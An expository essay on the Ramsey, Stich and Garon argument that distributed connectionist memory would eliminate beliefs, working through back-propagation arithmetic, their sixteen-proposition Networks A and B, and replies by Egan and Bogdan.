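# Propositional modularity and the connectionist argument for eliminativism

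## Beliefs, common sense and distributed networks

Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs, desires and similar mental states are separate inner states that each have a meaning and can each cause other thoughts and actions on their own. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that this claim is part of the ordinary understanding of the mind, and that one family of artificial neural networks contains nothing that fits it. They concluded that if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs, but they thought it too early to tell whether it does. Their critics have mostly attacked the step from the networks to the denial of belief.

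### Propositional attitudes and folk psychology

To believe that dogs have fur is to have an attitude, belief, towards the proposition that dogs have fur. Someone else might doubt the same proposition, or hope that it is true. Philosophers call all such states propositional attitudes. Most of a person's beliefs are not in use at any given moment. People who believe that dogs have fur still believe it while they look up train times. Philosophers call a belief standing when it is held but not in use, and occurrent when it is in use.

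Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and other attitudes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, John goes into the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator. The explanation depends on the content of his belief. If he had wanted a beer but believed it was in the garage, he would have gone there instead. Folk psychology explains inference in the same way. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will make the train late, and then learns that there is snow in the mountains, will typically come to believe that the train will be late.

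According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, the phrase "folk psychology" came into wide use in the 1980s. It can mean either the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would accept if asked, or whatever body of knowledge lets them predict one another's behavior, which they may be unable to put into words. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) is devoted to this ambiguity. The ambiguity matters to the connectionist argument because the evidence for what folk psychology includes would depend on which meaning is intended.

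Eliminativism is the claim that some kind of thing posited by a theory does not exist. Nearly everyone is an eliminativist about witches. People once explained local calamities by witchcraft, then found better explanations and concluded that there had never been any witches. Here the word means eliminativism about propositional attitudes, such as beliefs. This is much stronger than the claim that people often misjudge what others believe, or that psychologists will learn surprising things about belief. An eliminativist holds that "she believes that dogs have fur" is no more true of anyone than "she is a witch". It is hard to say how wrong a theory must be before we should conclude that the things it posits do not exist.

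The 1990 argument assumes that folk psychology is a theory and that beliefs are among the things it posits. Some philosophers deny this. Bogdan (1993), for example, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, takes folk psychology to be a socially motivated practice of gathering and sharing information about other people.

### How a feed-forward network computes

Connectionism is the programme of explaining mental abilities with artificial neural networks. Such a network consists of many simple units, each with a number called its activation value. Connections link the units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight, which may be positive or negative. In a feed-forward network, the units are arranged in layers and the signal travels one way. The modeller sets the values of the input units to encode, say, a sentence. Those values determine the values of the next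 layer, and so on up to the output units, whose values are the network's output. The layers between the input and output units are called hidden layers.

Each hidden or output unit does two things. It first adds up what reaches it, multiplying the value *a* of every unit below it by the weight *w* of the connection between them. To this it adds a constant of its own, the bias *b*:

x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

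Then it passes the sum through a squashing function, which turns any number, however large or small, into one between 0 and 1. The standard choice is the logistic function:

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A sum of zero gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives something close to 1, and a large negative sum something close to 0.

Suppose a unit has three inputs with values 1, 1 and 0, weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.7, and a bias of 0.5. The sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If this is an output unit, and the modeller reads values near 1 as "true" and values near 0 as "false", the result is closer to "true" but not close to 1. The third weight made no difference because the unit it comes from was off, but it might change the answer on another input.

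The weights start as small random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them. The relevant procedure here is back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made famous. It requires a set of inputs with the right output for each. The network computes its answer, and the procedure measures the error as half the squared difference between the answer and the target, added up over all output units and all examples. The procedure then uses calculus to find the rate at which the error changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

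Suppose the target for the unit above was 1. The error's sensitivity to the sum x is the output minus the target, −0.27, times the slope of the logistic function at that point, y(1 − y), or 0.20. The product is about −0.053. For each weight, this is multiplied by the input on that connection, which was 1 for the first two and 0 for the third. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises from 2 to 2.026 and the second from −1.5 to −1.474, while the third does not change. The bias, which Rumelhart and colleagues treat as a weight on an extra input fixed at 1, rises to 0.526. Given the same input again, the unit now outputs 0.75 instead of 0.73.

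Hidden units need one more step because they have no target values. The procedure works out how much a hidden unit contributed to the error by taking the sensitivity of each unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplying it by the weight of the connecting link, and adding the results. It then handles the hidden unit's incoming weights as before and moves down to the layer below. The method is called backpropagation because it works backward through the network in this way.

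This arithmetic illustrates most of the facts that matter to the philosophical dispute. A single lesson changed every weight on a connection from an active unit. The next lesson will change many of the same weights again, perhaps in the opposite direction. By the end of training, each weight has a value that works fairly well for the whole set of lessons and need not be a record of any one of them.

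### Nodes, single connections and shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues contrast connectionist networks with an earlier psychological model of memory, the kind of semantic network that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed. In such a network, each stored proposition has its own node, and labelled links tie that node to the concepts the proposition is about. The proposition that dogs have fur is one node, with links to "dog" and "fur", and the proposition that cats have paws is another. To model forgetting that dogs have fur, one erases the first node and its links and leaves everything else as it was. Remembering is modelled as activation spreading along the links from the concepts in a question, and psychologists used assumptions about how it spreads to predict the speed and accuracy of people's answers. A search may end without reaching the node for cats and paws, and in that case there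 is a plain sense in which that memory played no part.

A neural network can be designed to work in much the same way. One unit might stand for being a dog and another for having fur, with a strong positive weight on the connection from the first to the second. That weight can be treated as the network's record that dogs have fur, and cutting the connection removes the record. This is local storage, in which each item of information has a place that holds little else.

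In distributed storage, each item of information depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many items. In an early example, Rumelhart and colleagues took two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each, and wrote the kinship facts as triples of a person, a relationship, and the person who stands in it. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", the network had to turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 triples, it also got the remaining four right. Colin has his own input unit, but it feeds six hidden units that serve all 24 people. From there on, every fact about Colin runs through weights that also carry facts about everybody else, so no weight is dedicated to the fact of who his aunts are.

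Several of the six units nevertheless had meanings that can be stated in ordinary words. One mainly registered whether a person was English or Italian, another the person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. These distinctions were not in the input but emerged during training. The network therefore had interpretable units even though it stored its facts across shared weights, so distributed storage and uninterpretable units are different things, though people often speak as if they were the same. Ramsey and colleagues list them as separate conditions on the networks their argument is about, though they suspect that uninterpretable units nearly always come with distributed storage.

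"Distributed" can also describe an activation pattern, the list of values that a network's units take while it processes one input. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, responded to vowels with one pattern across all its hidden units and to consonants with another, with no hidden unit dedicated to either category. Each new input replaces the activation pattern but leaves the weights the same. When philosophers ask where a network stores the information that dogs have fur while it processes something else, they are asking about the weights.

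### How the question arose

The term "propositional modularity" goes back to Stephen Stich's book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), or at least to a suggestion in it. Ramsey and colleagues credit the term to half a dozen pages of the book, and Bogdan traces the notion to the same pages. According to Bogdan, Stich was already uneasy there about models that store beliefs as a stock of mental sentences, because without further structure such a store does little to help a person find the right sentence when they need to recall it. The book appeared three years before the paper on back-propagation.

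Paul Smolensky, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, worked out an alternative in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He began by distinguishing two ways of doing things. A novice in physics solves a problem by consciously following rules one after another, and a program that manipulates symbols describes this well. An expert mostly sees what to do, as a fluent speaker finds the next word. Cognitive scientists had generally supposed that the expert follows rules too, but unconsciously, and that these rules apply to inner symbols that mean roughly what words mean. Smolensky called that approach the symbolic paradigm and proposed another for the intuitive part of the mind. In his account, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and every unit takes part in many such patterns. A single unit responds to features below the level of concepts. For example,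 in a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained to form past tenses, the word "go" was a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

Smolensky called this "subsymbolic". Ramsey and colleagues applied the term to networks whose individual hidden units and weights do not stand for anything expressible in ordinary concepts. Their use is a little more demanding than Smolensky's, which also covers the features of "go", even though a phonetician could say what those are.

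His boldest hypothesis was that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive thinking exists only at the level of the units. Descriptions in terms of concepts would still be possible, but they would be incomplete or only approximate. He also rejected the view that a network is just the hardware that runs a symbolic program, and wrote that his hypothesis would be wrong if that were so. But he called it "far from clear" that connectionist models were powerful enough for high-level cognitive tasks, and he expected a substantial empirical test to be at least a decade away.

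Smolensky's article compared symbolic theories to classical mechanics, which physicists still use although quantum mechanics is more accurate. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, one of the replies printed with the article, Stich answered that classical mechanics is, strictly speaking, false, and that a closer comparison was the theory of caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists took heat to consist of. Caloric theory supported decades of serious research and some good predictions. But the kinetic theory did better and contained nothing resembling the fluid, so people concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich thought that if Smolensky was right, mental symbols would also turn out not to exist, a conclusion Smolensky had not drawn.

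Stich's reason was the contrast between nodes and shared weights. Suppose a man who believed that the hippie touched the debutante changes his mind. A symbolic model records the change by attaching a "not" to the structure that stored the old belief, leaving the rest of that structure intact. A connectionist retrains the network until it answers "no", which changes weights throughout the network. Stich said there will generally be no identifiable group of elements that stood for the proposition both before and after. He admitted that whether two kinds of thing are different enough for elimination is a judgment call. He also had no network to support his claim about what generally happens.

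The commentary also gave only half of an argument. Stich opened by announcing that folk psychology and symbolic theories of the mind were both in trouble, but he dealt only with the symbolic theories and left folk psychology "for another occasion". Folk psychology is the harder target. Symbolic theorists explicitly propose separate, movable symbols, so a network without them is plainly a rival to their theories. Someone who says that John believes there is a beer in the refrigerator proposes nothing about how John's memory is laid out, at least not explicitly. To extend the argument to beliefs, Stich needed to show that ordinary talk of belief also requires separate inner states. Two years later he, Ramsey and Garon argued that it does, and they trained a small network to show what a memory without such states would look like.

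## The 1990 argument and its sixteen-proposition network

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like their networks, then there are no beliefs. They leave open whether it does, and they say that readers who find it absurd to deny that people have beliefs are free to conclude instead that the networks are the wrong model of memory. They expected the argument to please Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of connectionism who held that thinking requires sentence-like inner symbols. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, treats the argument as a possible defence of symbolic theories of the mind before arguing against it.

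### The premises and the conclusion

The paper does not number its steps, but they are explicit enough to number:

1. Folk psychology treats propositional attitudes as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause other attitudes and behavior. This is propositional modularity.
2. Networks of a certain family contain no states of that kind.
3. So these networks contain nothing that we could plausibly identify with a belief.
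4. If a better theory replaces an older one, and nothing in the better theory could plausibly be what the older theory was talking about, we should conclude that the things the older theory posited do not exist.
5. Therefore, if networks of this family turn out to give the best account of human belief and memory, there are no propositional attitudes.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich later condensed this argument to two premises, that folk psychology requires propositional modularity and that the networks violate it. If both are true, folk psychology conflicts with the networks, but beliefs may still exist, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there are no planets. Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory "ontologically conservative" if the new theory keeps the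 old entities or reduces them to its own, as physicists reduced temperature to the average kinetic energy of molecules, and "ontologically radical" otherwise. They have no general test for distinguishing the two, so the fourth step rests on the kind of judgment call that Stich had already admitted to, namely that weights and units are too unlike beliefs for one to turn out to be the other.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, numbers the steps differently and highlights an easily missed inference. On her reading, Ramsey and colleagues first observe that no identifiable part of the network represents any one proposition, then infer that the representation of a single proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network does. Egan replies that this follows only if a representation needs its own separate part of the network to have effects, and that they give no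 argument for this.

### What propositional modularity requires

Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain, lose or use one separately from the rest. Ramsey and colleagues appeal to what it makes sense to say, for example that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only where he hid his car keys. They accept that beliefs require a background, since nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. But they claim that once the background is in place, a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the others.

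Beliefs are semantically interpretable in that each has a meaning, such as that the train will be late or that dogs have fur. Folk psychology uses these meanings in its generalisations. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby, and English speakers who say "There is a cat in the yard" typically believe that there is a cat in the yard. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that common sense treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectable predicate, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A predicate is projectable if what holds of the observed cases can be expected of new ones. "Is made of copper" is projectable because if several copper wires conduct electricity, the next one probably will too. "Is a coin in my pocket" is not projectable, since if the first three coins I pull out were minted in 1985, I have no reason to expect the same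 of the fourth.

The last part of propositional modularity is that beliefs are causes. Combined with discreteness, this means that one belief can produce a result while another, which would have led to the same result, plays no part. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has two reasons for going to her office and may act on only one, and with Inspector Clouseau, who has two grounds for thinking the butler is lying and may use only one. Stich later called this consequence the principle of individual efficacy, a name he took from the philosopher Andy Clark. According to this principle, there is usually a definite answer to whether a particular belief played a causal role on a given occasion. Most of what Ramsey and colleagues say against the networks concerns this principle.

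Propositional modularity is unrelated to the better-known modularity of Fodor's 1983 book, which is about whether the mind has specialised systems for tasks such as vision and language.

The evidence that ordinary people are committed to all this consists of examples that the authors expect readers to find natural. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) conceded that philosophers on all sides, himself included, had acted as though they could determine the content of folk psychology from the armchair. He now thought that if the debate does depend on what ordinary people think, somebody would have to do the empirical work.

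According to Ramsey and colleagues, nearly every psychological model of propositional memory before connectionism, apart from the behaviorists', was easily compatible with propositional modularity. Some models stored beliefs as strings of symbols and moved a few at a time into a small working memory. Others used networks of labelled nodes, and still others used rules for what to do under given conditions. In all of them, some memories are active during a given inference and the rest are dormant. Ramsey and colleagues could therefore present connectionist memory as a real departure from earlier models.

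### Three conditions on the networks

The argument applies only to neural networks that meet three conditions, each of which rules out a way that beliefs might survive.

The model must store its information in a widely distributed way. Ramsey and colleagues require not only that many facts share the same weights, but also that the representation of a particular proposition cannot be isolated anywhere in the hidden units, weights and biases. They cite Smolensky's observation that when such a system fails because it has represented the world wrongly, there may be no particular part responsible for the error, whereas a programmer can often find the false entry in a database.

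The hidden units must also be subsymbolic, which means they have no meanings that ordinary words could express. This excludes some networks with distributed storage, such as the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues, which had a unit for nationality. Someone might hope to build beliefs out of such units.

Finally, the modeller must offer the network as a model of cognition, not of how the brain implements some other cognitive model. The same word-processing program can run on computers with very different circuits, and an engineer who describes the circuits doesn't contradict someone who describes the program. Similarly, if a neural network were merely the brain's way of running a semantic network, which has a separate node for each proposition, those nodes would still exist at the level of the program, and beliefs could be identified with them. The argument is therefore restricted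 to networks that compete with semantic networks as accounts of the same thing. This condition concerns how people interpret the network, so the same trained network could meet it as one psychologist interprets it and fail it as another does. Ramsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a level of explanation, which the condition presupposes, is far from clear.

They also say that the three conditions do not define a sharply bounded class of models. They think it is enough if a significant class of models conflicts with propositional modularity, and they built one such model as an illustration.

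### Network A

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It classifies simple sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. Each sentence is coded as 16 digits, one per input unit. The first eight digits stand for the animal and the last eight for what it is said to have. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by back-propagation on 16 sentences, ten true and six false, and stopped when its output was consistently above .9 for every true sentence and below .1 for every false one.

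The table gives the codes and the target answers. A dash marks a combination that was not among the sixteen.

| Property | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
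| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

Take "Dogs have fur", which is 11000011 00001111. This turns on eight input units: 1, 2, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15 and 16. Each hidden unit adds up the weights on its connections from those eight, adds its own bias, and squashes the result. Ramsey and colleagues report the values of the four hidden units as (21, 75, 73, 12), which makes sense if we read them as hundredths: 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12. With the standard logistic function, the sums before squashing must have been about −1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and −2.0. The output unit then multiplies the four values by its own weights, which we can call v₁ to v₄, and adds its bias c:

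0.21v₁ + 0.75v₂ + 0.73v₃ + 0.12v₄ + c

For the output to exceed .9, this total has to be greater than about 2.2. For a false sentence, the total has to be below about −2.2. Training had to find a single set of weights and biases that met these conditions for all ten true sentences and all six false ones.

Training had to set 73 numbers in the network: 64 weights between the 16 input units and the four hidden units, four weights between the hidden units and the output unit, and five biases. The answer to "Dogs have fur" depends on 41 of them: the 32 weights from the eight active input units, the four output weights and the five biases. The other 32 weights have no effect because their inputs are zero. The answer to "Cats have fur" also depends on 41 numbers, 33 of which it shares with "Dogs have fur".

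None of the 73 weights and biases belongs to a single proposition. The output weights and the biases are used to compute every answer. The weights from input units 7 and 8, which are on only for dogs, are used for all six sentences about dogs, including the false ones. Each input unit is on for at least five of the sixteen sentences, except units 9 and 10, which are off for all of them. The weights from units 9 and 10 therefore have no effect in Network A, and every other weight and bias is used for several sentences.

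This is what Ramsey and colleagues mean when they say that the network stores its information holistically. In their view, it makes no sense to ask, as one could of a semantic network, whether the representation of "Cats have paws" played a role when the network answered a question about dogs and fur. Most of the weights that helped produce that answer also help produce the answer about cats and paws, and nothing else could count as the representation of "Cats have paws" being used or not.

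Ramsey and colleagues also tested Network A on two sentences that were not in its training set. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They report this to rebut the charge that such networks can only repeat what they have been taught.

The way the properties are coded makes the network's success less surprising. Apart from the first two digits, which are always 0, each property code in the table consists of three pairs, each either 11 or 00. The codes for scales, fins and gills have one pair of ones, those for fur, paws and legs have two, and the code for fleas has three. In all sixteen lessons, a sentence about dogs or cats is true if its property code has at least two pairs of ones, and a sentence about fish is true if its property code has exactly one. A network that had learned only this rule would get every lesson right, as well as the two new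 sentences and the three other combinations in the table that Network A never saw in training.

We cannot tell from two answers whether Network A learned this rule or something messier. If it did learn the rule, I think we should expect it to have no separate part for each of the sixteen propositions, since it would have learned one regularity rather than sixteen facts, but it would also be a poor guide to how a network stores facts that follow from no regularity, such as where Henry left his keys.

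### Network B

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs", coded 11110000 11001000. Network B therefore stores all of Network A's propositions plus one. They drew two conclusions from the comparison.

No part of Network B encodes the added proposition, that fish have eggs. A semantic network would have gained one node for it. Networks A and B differ in many places, but according to Ramsey and colleagues, these differences do not correspond to anything like a separate belief.

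The widespread differences between the two networks' weights are weak evidence on their own. Training begins from small random weights, and if Network B began from a different set, its weights would have differed from Network A's throughout even without the extra proposition. The sharing of weights within each network is better evidence because it does not depend on comparing the two.

Ramsey and colleagues' second conclusion is that networks storing the same information share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. Networks A and B could both model someone who believes that dogs have fur. So could a network trained on a few more or a few fewer sentences, and each of these would differ from A and B as much as A and B differ from each other. Indefinitely many networks store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues call the collection a "chaotically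 disjunctive set". The only way to specify it in terms of weights and units would be to list its members.

Folk psychology and the older psychological models, by contrast, treat the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, a group about which there are laws to discover. A psychologist testing a semantic network might assume that subjects who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will, with a certain probability, remember it. Those who remember it may differ in many other ways, but the theory predicts that the memory will behave alike in all of them. If connectionist psychology has no such category, it has no use for "believes that dogs have fur" as a scientific predicate. Ramsey and colleagues credit this formulation of the conflict to Fodor, who would have kept the beliefs and rejected the networks.

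The second conclusion could be true even if the first were false. Suppose every network had a separate part for "Dogs have fur", but the sort of part differed from network to network. We could then ask whether that part had been active in any one network, but the networks might still have no projectable feature in common. The second conclusion also depends on counting only features that connectionist theory can describe. All these networks share the feature of answering "true" to "Dogs have fur", and someone who thinks that connectionists may use descriptions of that sort will not accept that the set is chaotic.

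### Toy models and hidden codes

Ramsey and colleagues agree that Networks A and B are "tiny toys", built to make a point clearly. They report three reasons that critics gave for thinking that bigger versions would also fail as serious models of human memory. Some critics, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, doubted that the approach would scale up, because it is easy to teach a network fifteen or twenty propositions but perhaps impossible to teach it hundreds of thousands. Others said that such networks cannot draw inferences or generalise. Critics also pointed out that people can learn one fact at a time. If someone tells Henry that the keys are in the refrigerator, he remembers it, whereas Network A would need retraining.

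Ramsey and colleagues answer only the charge about generalisation in any detail, with the two sentences about cats. Their main reply is that they do not need to answer, because they are defending a conditional. If no such network could model human memory, the antecedent is false and the conditional is true, so they "win by default".

This is logically correct, but it does little to defend the argument, since "If the moon is made of cheese, there are no beliefs" is true in the same sense. The 1990 conditional is interesting because distributed memory is supposed to have a real connection to the absence of beliefs, and because human memory might really be distributed in the relevant way. Doubts about scale and learning don't affect that connection, but they do make the conclusion less likely to be true of us.

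A more threatening objection is that the networks may store propositions separately after all, in a way that nobody has noticed. When a computer stores a word-processor document, pieces of one sentence may sit at scattered memory addresses with complicated links between them, and someone looking at the contents of those addresses would struggle to locate the sentence. But a person who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others intact, so the sentence is functionally discrete even though it is not stored in one place. Perhaps a trained network stores propositions in a similar way, and its table of weights only looks disordered.

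This objection challenges the link between connectionism and eliminativism, so Ramsey and colleagues could not answer it by saying that they win by default. They concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out such a hidden code, and that if someone discovered one, their argument "would be seriously undermined". But they say the critic must give some reason to think that a hidden code is likely, not merely possible. They also reject two candidates for the hidden states: the activation patterns of the hidden units and the network's dispositions to produce those patterns.

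Their definition of distributed storage complicates the concession, because it covers only networks in which nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition. If someone found a hidden code in Network A, Network A would turn out not to belong to the family, so this would not refute the conditional. But the conditional would no longer have Network A as its example, and we would have to wonder whether other networks that look distributed belong to the family either.

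For one of the seventeen propositions, the published codes are enough to find something close to what the critic wants. Input units 9 and 10 are off for all sixteen original sentences, but the code for "eggs" turns both on. In Network B, the eight weights that lead from these two units therefore affect the answer to "Fish have eggs" and to no other sentence in the training set. Standard back-propagation does not change a weight when its input is zero, so it would have adjusted these weights only when the network was trained on that sentence.

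We can therefore remove the proposition by itself. For each hidden unit, we calculate how much the sum it receives for "Fish have eggs" exceeds the sum it receives for "Fish have legs", which Network B has learned is false. We then subtract that amount from the weight on the unit's connection from input unit 9. All four hidden units will now respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have legs", and the network will answer "false". A smaller change of the same kind would leave the output near .5, which is perhaps a better model of forgetting. Neither change affects the answers to the other sixteen sentences, because input unit 9 is off for all of them.

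Ramsey and colleagues could fairly reply that this is an accident of how they coded "eggs". It would not have happened if they had used the same digits as for the other properties, and if the training set had included "Dogs have eggs", the eight weights would have served that sentence too. The eight weights also do not store the proposition on their own, since the answer still depends on the shared weights and biases. The example still contradicts their statement that every weight in these networks carries information about many propositions, and it involves the proposition they added to illustrate that point. But it does not establish that distributed networks in general store propositions separately.

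## Whether common sense requires separate belief states

The first premise of the 1990 argument is that the everyday understanding of belief requires separate inner states. If it doesn't, someone whose memory lacks such states could still have beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues support the premise with examples of what people find natural to say. Their critics dispute both the examples and what follows from them.

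### Henry's car keys

It makes sense, however unlikely it may be, to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues think this is perhaps the most obvious sign that people take beliefs to be separable. It also makes sense to say that someone has gained a single belief. If someone tells Henry that the keys are in the refrigerator, he may or may not also conclude that he did not leave them in the ignition. He may even have believed for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom for them. Ramsey and colleagues cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who notes that this kind of absent-mindedness is common in literature and ordinary life and sometimes ends in disaster.

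Henry no longer has the belief after his nap. During the search of the bedroom he still has it, but it does not affect where he looks. The 1990 argument depends more on cases like the search, because its main claim about Network A concerns which stored propositions play a causal role.

Ramsey and colleagues also rely on the fact that everyday generalisations depend on what a belief is about. This is good evidence that people treat "believes that the keys are in the refrigerator" as a projectable predicate, but weaker evidence that they think of the belief as a separate item inside Henry. "Weighs ninety kilos" also supports generalisations, for instance about what happens when Henry sits on a flimsy chair, but his weight is not a separate item inside him.

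The nap story also makes beliefs look easier to separate than they are. In the version Egan discusses, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone. He then also loses the beliefs that nobody can reach him by phone and that he has unplugged something. People ordinarily count these as different beliefs, so Egan doubts that anyone gains or loses beliefs strictly one at a time. Philosophers call this interdependence the holism of belief.

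Ramsey and colleagues answer that a single belief can come and go once its background is in place. This covers only what Henry must know before he can have the belief, while Egan's objection is about what else disappears with it. Her objection is stronger for some of her examples than for others. Henry could forget that it was the phone he unplugged and still remember that he unplugged something, but he could hardly remember that he unplugged the phone and forget that he unplugged something. So some beliefs do seem to disappear in small groups. Egan herself treats this as a qualification, and grants that folk psychology is committed to "something like propositional modularity".

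The qualification barely weakens the 1990 argument if the groups are small, since Network A has no separate part for a small group of related propositions either. The network separates large groups better, because some of its weights affect only its answers about dogs. Changing those weights could disrupt what it has learned about dogs without affecting its answers about cats and fish. But Henry's forgetting was narrower than that, since he did not lose everything he knew about cars.

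### Egan's minimalism

Egan grants something like modularity, then asks what must be true of the machinery of the mind for people to have beliefs of that kind. She thinks very little must be true of it, and calls her position minimalism. According to minimalism, people think of beliefs and desires as inner states that have contents and cause behavior, and they identify these states by their typical causes and effects. For example, someone who wants something and believes that only one action will get it will, other things being equal, take that action. Someone who fears an outcome typically does not want it. Rules like these don't describe how a brain, or a program running on one, produces the states.

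Egan objected to the 1990 inference, arguing that a representation can have effects without having its own part of the network. In support, she pointed out that researchers who write about distributed representations do not treat them as by-products that have no effects.

Egan then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the causal laws of connectionist theory never mention these representations. She argues that beliefs could still be causes, because the laws of a lower-level theory often leave out the structures that produce the effects described at a higher level. Her example, which Robert McCauley suggested, is the gene that molecular geneticists say causes sickle-cell anaemia. The gene consists of some complex chemical structure, and Egan thinks it very unlikely that exactly this structure matters to biochemical theory, but nobody would conclude from this that the gene causes nothing.

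Egan applies the same example to discreteness. To a geneticist, the sickle-cell gene is a distinct item with a distinct role in development, even if its chemical components have no distinct role in biochemistry. She concludes that beliefs can be as discrete as folk psychology requires without being discrete in the cognitive theory one level down. Requiring discreteness at every level would also threaten the symbols of older computational theories, since nobody assumes that each symbol has its own neural hardware. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* uses genetics similarly against Paul and Patricia Churchland, two prominent eliminativists. Classical genetics did not reduce to molecular genetics, but that is no reason to eliminate it.

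Sickle-cell anaemia is an awkward example for Egan. She writes that the gene has no biochemical characterisation, but Vernon Ingram found in the 1950s that sickle-cell haemoglobin differs from normal haemoglobin in a single amino acid, and biologists later traced the difference to one base in the DNA. The gene occupies a definite stretch of a chromosome, and scientists can alter it while leaving other genes alone. In this respect it is more like a node in a semantic network than anything in Network A. The example supports Egan's claim that biochemists may have no use for the category, but not her further claim that something can be discrete at one level without a discrete structure at the level below.

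Two ripples crossing on a pond would be a better analogy for her view. Where they cross, both ripples move every drop of water, so neither has any water of its own. They are still two ripples, and either could have crossed the pond without the other. But small ripples stay distinct because their heights simply add where they meet. The propositions in a trained network may not combine this way, and the nonlinear squashing function in each unit gives some reason to doubt that they do.

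Even if distributed representations are causes, Egan has not yet shown that they can act separately, which Ramsey and colleagues also require. For example, Alice has two reasons for going to the office, to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and on a given day perhaps only one of them causes her to go. In reconstructing the 1990 argument, Egan attributes to folk psychology only the claim that particular beliefs play causal roles on particular occasions, and leaves out the claim that other beliefs the person has sometimes play none.

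The omission matters in Network A, where the answers to "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" depend mostly on the same weights and biases. If, as Egan holds, the representation of cats having fur has real effects and extends over all the weights and biases that the answer about cats depends on, then most of that representation also helps produce the answer about dogs. This rebuts the charge that the representation has no causal role, but it makes it harder to say that the network answered the question about dogs without using its representation of cats having fur.

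Egan could appeal to her point about levels and say that, at the level of folk psychology, it is true that Alice went to the office because she wanted to send e-mail, even though no separate part of the network corresponds to that desire. But something must still differ between the days when she goes to send e-mail and the days when she goes to see the assistant. Egan suggests explaining beliefs in use by the current activation pattern of the hidden units, so she would presumably look for the difference there. Her minimalism therefore doesn't require a separate part, but it still requires some difference, which some distributed networks may be unable to provide.

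Minimalism puts some conditions on what is inside a believer. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. We could predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it, but its behavior would not come from beliefs and desires of its own. She finds the same attitude in courts, which would not convict someone of murder for killing under a hypnotist's control. If most people around us were such robots, folk psychology would be false. Egan thinks that only something this fantastical would clearly falsify it, and that nothing connectionists hope to discover comes close. *Folk Belief and Commonplace Belief* also accepts that beliefs are posits of a folk theory and that neuroscience might show there are none, but it rejects eliminativism.

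### Denials that common sense describes inner structure

Bogdan goes further than Egan and denies that commonsense psychology has any commitments about the architecture of the mind, beyond the trivial one that something in the head makes beliefs possible. He argues that propositional modularity can be read in two ways. If it means only that some architecture implements beliefs, people may well be committed to it, but no discovery about networks could conflict with it. Such a discovery could conflict with the stronger reading, that the architecture itself has separate, meaningful parts, but nobody has given good evidence that people are committed to that.

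Bogdan thinks the second reading has to be very strong. Beliefs are supposed to have their effects because of what they mean. A mental sentence gets its meaning from its parts, he argues, so it could have the right effects only if the mind builds such sentences from parts that it can recombine. People are sensitive to these parts when they attribute beliefs. For example, someone may believe that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is, if she doesn't know they are the same object. Eliminativists therefore end up crediting ordinary people with something like Fodor's theory of inner symbols that have a grammar.

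Ramsey and colleagues could decline to accept Bogdan's stronger reading, because their examples concern whole beliefs that people gain and lose and that have effects. The examples do not depend on how a belief is put together. Bogdan says that his conclusions also hold for the weaker reading, so his argument depends on how he interprets the evidence.

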